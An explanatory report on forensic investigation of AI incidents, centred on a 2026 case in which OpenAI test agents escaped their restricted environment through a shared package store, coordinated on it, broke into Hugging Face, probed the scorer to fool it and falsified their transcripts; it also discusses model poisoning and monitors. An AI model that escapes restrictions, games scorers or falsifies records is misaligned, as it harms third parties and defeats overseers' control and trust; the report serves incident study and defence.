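Conventional computer investigators collect the shortest-lived evidence first, starting with a machine's memory and ending with its archives. Dehghantanha and Homayoun adapt this order to AI systems:

| Order | Evidence | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Activations and other working data in the processor running the model | Until the next request, or less |
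| 2 | The context window: all the text the model received | Until the request ends, unless the software logs it |
| 3 | Network traffic and tool calls in transit | Moments, unless a recorder is already running |
| 4 | The server's main memory | Until the program or machine restarts |
| 5 | Logs of requests and answers | Until someone deletes them, if they existed at all |
| 6 | The retrieval store | Until staff change its documents |
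| 7 | Saved agent actions and agent memory | Varies with the software |
| 8 | Weights and saved training checkpoints | Long, for whoever holds them |
| 9 | Training data and training records | Longest, but usually only the developer has them |

The longest-lasting evidence is often the best for explaining a poisoned model, but the harmed company is the least likely to have it.

If the shop noticed suspicious refunds today, the first three kinds of evidence would already be gone unless its software had recorded them. Its staff should copy the server's memory before restarting anything, then suspend log deletion and take a dated copy of the retrieval store, agent records and configuration. On the same day, they should also ask the provider to keep the model version that produced the responses. The order is only a guide, since a log due for deletion tonight is more urgent than a retrieval store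 that nobody has edited for a year.

Stopping an attack can destroy evidence too. Restarting a compromised server may shut the attacker out, but it also wipes the memory.

### The financial assistant that promoted a fraudulent product

Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate their approach with an invented case. A financial firm uses another company's model in an assistant that can carry out transactions. Over several weeks, the assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction. The cause might be poisoned fine-tuning data, a corrupted document in the retrieval store, prompt injection, a model update or weak controls on the transaction tool.

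The firm has the logs but not the weights. It finds that the suspicious document alone doesn't reproduce the behaviour, and that the policy checks ran as configured. The software therefore didn't skip a check, though the firm may have configured the checks badly. The document could still have caused the behaviour together with something in the model. Because a model's answers vary, the firm would also need to replay the conversations many times before ruling out the document.

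The provider can examine the model itself. It links the steering to poisoned fine-tuning examples through training-data attribution, which estimates how much particular training examples contributed to an answer. The regulator can show that the assistant behaved harmfully but can't tell whether the model or its inputs caused the behavior. By then, the provider has also updated the model.

The provider could also have compared the deployed weights with a trusted copy, although it doesn't do so in the example. Each check rules out something different:

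| Check | What a clean result rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Policy log | The software skipped a check | The policy itself was too weak |
| Replay with the suspicious document | The document reliably causes the steering by itself | It works only in combination with something else |
| Comparison with trusted weights | Someone replaced or altered the model after the trusted copy was made | The trusted copy was already poisoned |

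The firm's final report assigns high confidence to the poisoned data, medium confidence to its account of what happened in the deployed system, and low confidence to the behaviour seen from outside. The first rating looks generous, because Dehghantanha and Homayoun themselves warn that training-data attribution is often approximate in large models and doesn't prove causation. A stronger test would be to repeat the fine-tuning without the suspect examples and see whether the steering stopped.

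### Which questions existing methods can answer

Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026), in *FALC*, are more cautious about evidence from inside a model. Their life-cycle model lists the traces an AI system leaves in each of seven stages: governance and quality assurance, data acquisition, data preparation, model development, integration into a larger system, deployment, and use. They give the stages no fixed order because an investigator who assumed an order might ignore later stages once an early stage looked suspicious.

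They then consider which questions investigators already have methods to answer from these traces. Established methods can show what actions an AI system performed, or whether someone replaced the model during deployment. Nobody yet has a forensic method for showing how a change in the training data affected the model, or for reliably linking an agent's action to a user's input.

Methods for explaining a model's answers may not fill this gap, because Staeves and colleagues report that nobody has evaluated their value as forensic evidence. Most also need valid inputs, which an investigator may not have, and give results with an unknown margin of error. A court would have good reason to question the results. Staeves and colleagues recommend starting with ordinary documents, audits and version histories, and often leaving the model itself until last.

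They tested their list of traces on one real case, the US investigation of the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. All 30 AI-related items in the public files fitted one of the stages. But 26 belonged to governance and quality assurance, including rules on seat belts and mobile phones, and none were model weights or training data. The test therefore supports starting with documents but provides little evidence about how to investigate a poisoned language model.

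### How Hugging Face noticed and reconstructed the intrusion

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced that an attacker had broken into part of its internal systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attacker used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's servers, then collected credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face identified the attacker as a system of AI agents but didn't know which model the agents used.

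Hugging Face noticed the intrusion through its own monitoring, which uses a language model to sort security telemetry. Staff recognised the attack from several related signals, not from any single alert. Hugging Face doesn't give the time of the first signal or the system's false-positive rate. It has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a staff member within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests the weekend response could have been faster.

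The main evidence was a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker. Staff used AI agents to put the actions in order, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the usual days. Fortune (2026) later reported a total of 17,600 actions, most of which had failed. Investigators had to sort through the failures to find the actions that succeeded.

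Hugging Face found no evidence that the attacker had changed any public model or dataset. Many companies download models from the site, and one that had recorded a model's hash before the intrusion could check that model by downloading the same version again and comparing the hashes.

Hugging Face had to investigate the model behind the attack as a black box. Its detailed logs recorded the agents' commands but not their instructions or reasoning, so the company could reconstruct the agents' actions but not the reasons for them.

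### How OpenAI traced the agents to its own tests

The agents came from OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The test, called ExploitGym, ran with some safeguards switched off, and the agents were not supposed to have internet access. They got around this restriction through Artifactory, a shared store of software packages, which they also used as a message board.

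OpenAI's technical report shows that the company had several warnings before it made the connection:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team notices message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to ExploitGym, but they advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken over Artifactory |
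| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests after rebuilding Artifactory |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected its data |
| 19 July | An alert reveals unusual account activity inside OpenAI |
| 20 July | The two companies match their evidence |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its agents' involvement |

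The alert on 19 July concerned an attack on OpenAI's systems, and at first nobody connected it with Hugging Face. The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials in files they had preserved from an outside storage account that the agents had used. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials during its own response. Its investigators had also found the storage account and the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server.

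A stolen credential alone would have been weak evidence, because several attackers can find the same one. The address and storage account made the match much stronger, especially since the two companies had begun their investigations separately.

The alert on 27 June came two weeks before the intrusion. Responders traced it to the right test but let the test continue, and a better detector wouldn't have changed that decision. OpenAI says the monitors it now uses, which read a model's written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI expanded this monitoring after the incident, so this result doesn't show how well it would catch a different incident.

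Neither company mentions using an AIBOM or an ancestry test to trace the agents. Hugging Face had no weights to compare, and the model responsible for most of the activity was an unreleased research model. Lineage became useful once OpenAI knew which model to look for. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving that model's family, and two days later it stopped training and running models derived from that model. On 29 July it shut down another member of the family that it had missed, which suggests that even a developer with full access may not have a complete list of a model's relatives.

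A search limited to related models could also be too narrow. On 19 July, agents using a different internal model found keys that earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used them to regain control of it. The keys were in shared storage, so this could have happened whatever the model's ancestry.

### What the independent investigators could check

OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to examine the agents' behaviour. After six days at OpenAI, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and roughly 700 of them had joined the attack. Early coverage, such as Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), had referred to a single agent in its headline.

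The investigators worked mainly from a copy of the message board, from which they reassembled more than 70,000 messages and files, and from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. They traced a sample of 100 messages back to the transcripts and concluded that they had slightly over 90% of the agents' message-board activity.

OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. It later added a wider set covering agents that had used the board, and the investigators changed their conclusions and substantially revised their report.

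#### Why the agents attacked

Many of the agents had impossible tasks because the software flaw they were supposed to exploit couldn't be used in the required way. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, but OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. This is good evidence that impossible tasks contributed to the behaviour.

OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to copy. Wijk and colleagues concluded from the agents' reasoning that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Hugging Face couldn't have used its logs to tell which motive the agents had, since the same stolen files might have served either purpose.

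#### Falsified and missing records

The agents also looked for ways to falsify their transcripts, because they wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had reached their answers. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contain false entries in which an agent appears to run one command while running another. All the examples the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but they can't rule out more skilful falsification, which would have been harder to find.

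OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its scorers and monitors ultimately see. That claim is hard to reconcile with false entries in the transcripts OpenAI gave the investigators, unless the two reports refer to different runs or different logs. The investigators hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publication, so they couldn't address the difference.

Some evidence was also missing because recent parts of the agents' transcripts disappeared when their isolated environments reset. Agents had gained administrator rights over Artifactory before OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, so they could have changed messages. The investigators found no successful deletion and considered a significant change unlikely.

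#### The limits that OpenAI set

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The investigation's formal period began on 26 June, but almost all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. The investigators didn't examine how the behaviour arose in training, the later attack on OpenAI's systems or the company's response to the incident. They also couldn't query the main research model, because OpenAI had cut off access to it.

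OpenAI could remove confidential information from the published report. The investigators took no payment, though they accepted about $400,000 worth of free model use. They admit considering whether harsh treatment might discourage companies from inviting outsiders, but they stand by their conclusions.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have the causes of the most serious ones investigated, preferably by independent researchers. These investigations would cover how training produced an agent's motives, which was outside the scope of the Hugging Face investigation.

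### Using AI models to read the evidence

Hugging Face first tried to analyse its logs with leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The logs contained real attack commands, and Hugging Face says the safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

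Wijk and colleagues ran into a similar problem at OpenAI, which had to switch off its cybersecurity filters for them. Most investigators can't count on a provider doing this during an incident. Hugging Face advises that, before an incident, companies choose and test a model they can run themselves. They should test its accuracy too, because Hugging Face doesn't report how many mistakes GLM-5.2 made.

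The transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, contained far more text than the outside investigators could read, so they used agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise them. About 5% of the agents in the attack had used the same model. The investigators were therefore relying on GPT-5.6 Sol to report misconduct by other copies of itself, as well as by the research model.

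They had already caught GPT-5.6 Sol making mistakes. One analysis agent left out a large amount of data from a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The model also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an attacking agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and gave it a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive.

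Wijk and colleagues found no case in which GPT-5.6 Sol had lied in its analysis, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed. They checked some of its work by hand, which was difficult because short passages made little sense without the surrounding text. They also say they couldn't have completed the investigation in the time available without AI.

Investigators can estimate how often a model makes ordinary mistakes by checking a random sample of its work. If they checked 300 randomly chosen classifications and found no errors, the true error rate would probably be below 1%, though that could still mean nearly 700 mistakes in 70,000 messages. Random checks are less useful against deliberate deception, because a model could misreport only a few crucial messages. Investigators could read the passages behind their main conclusions themselves and have another company's model search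 the same records for anything the first model left out.
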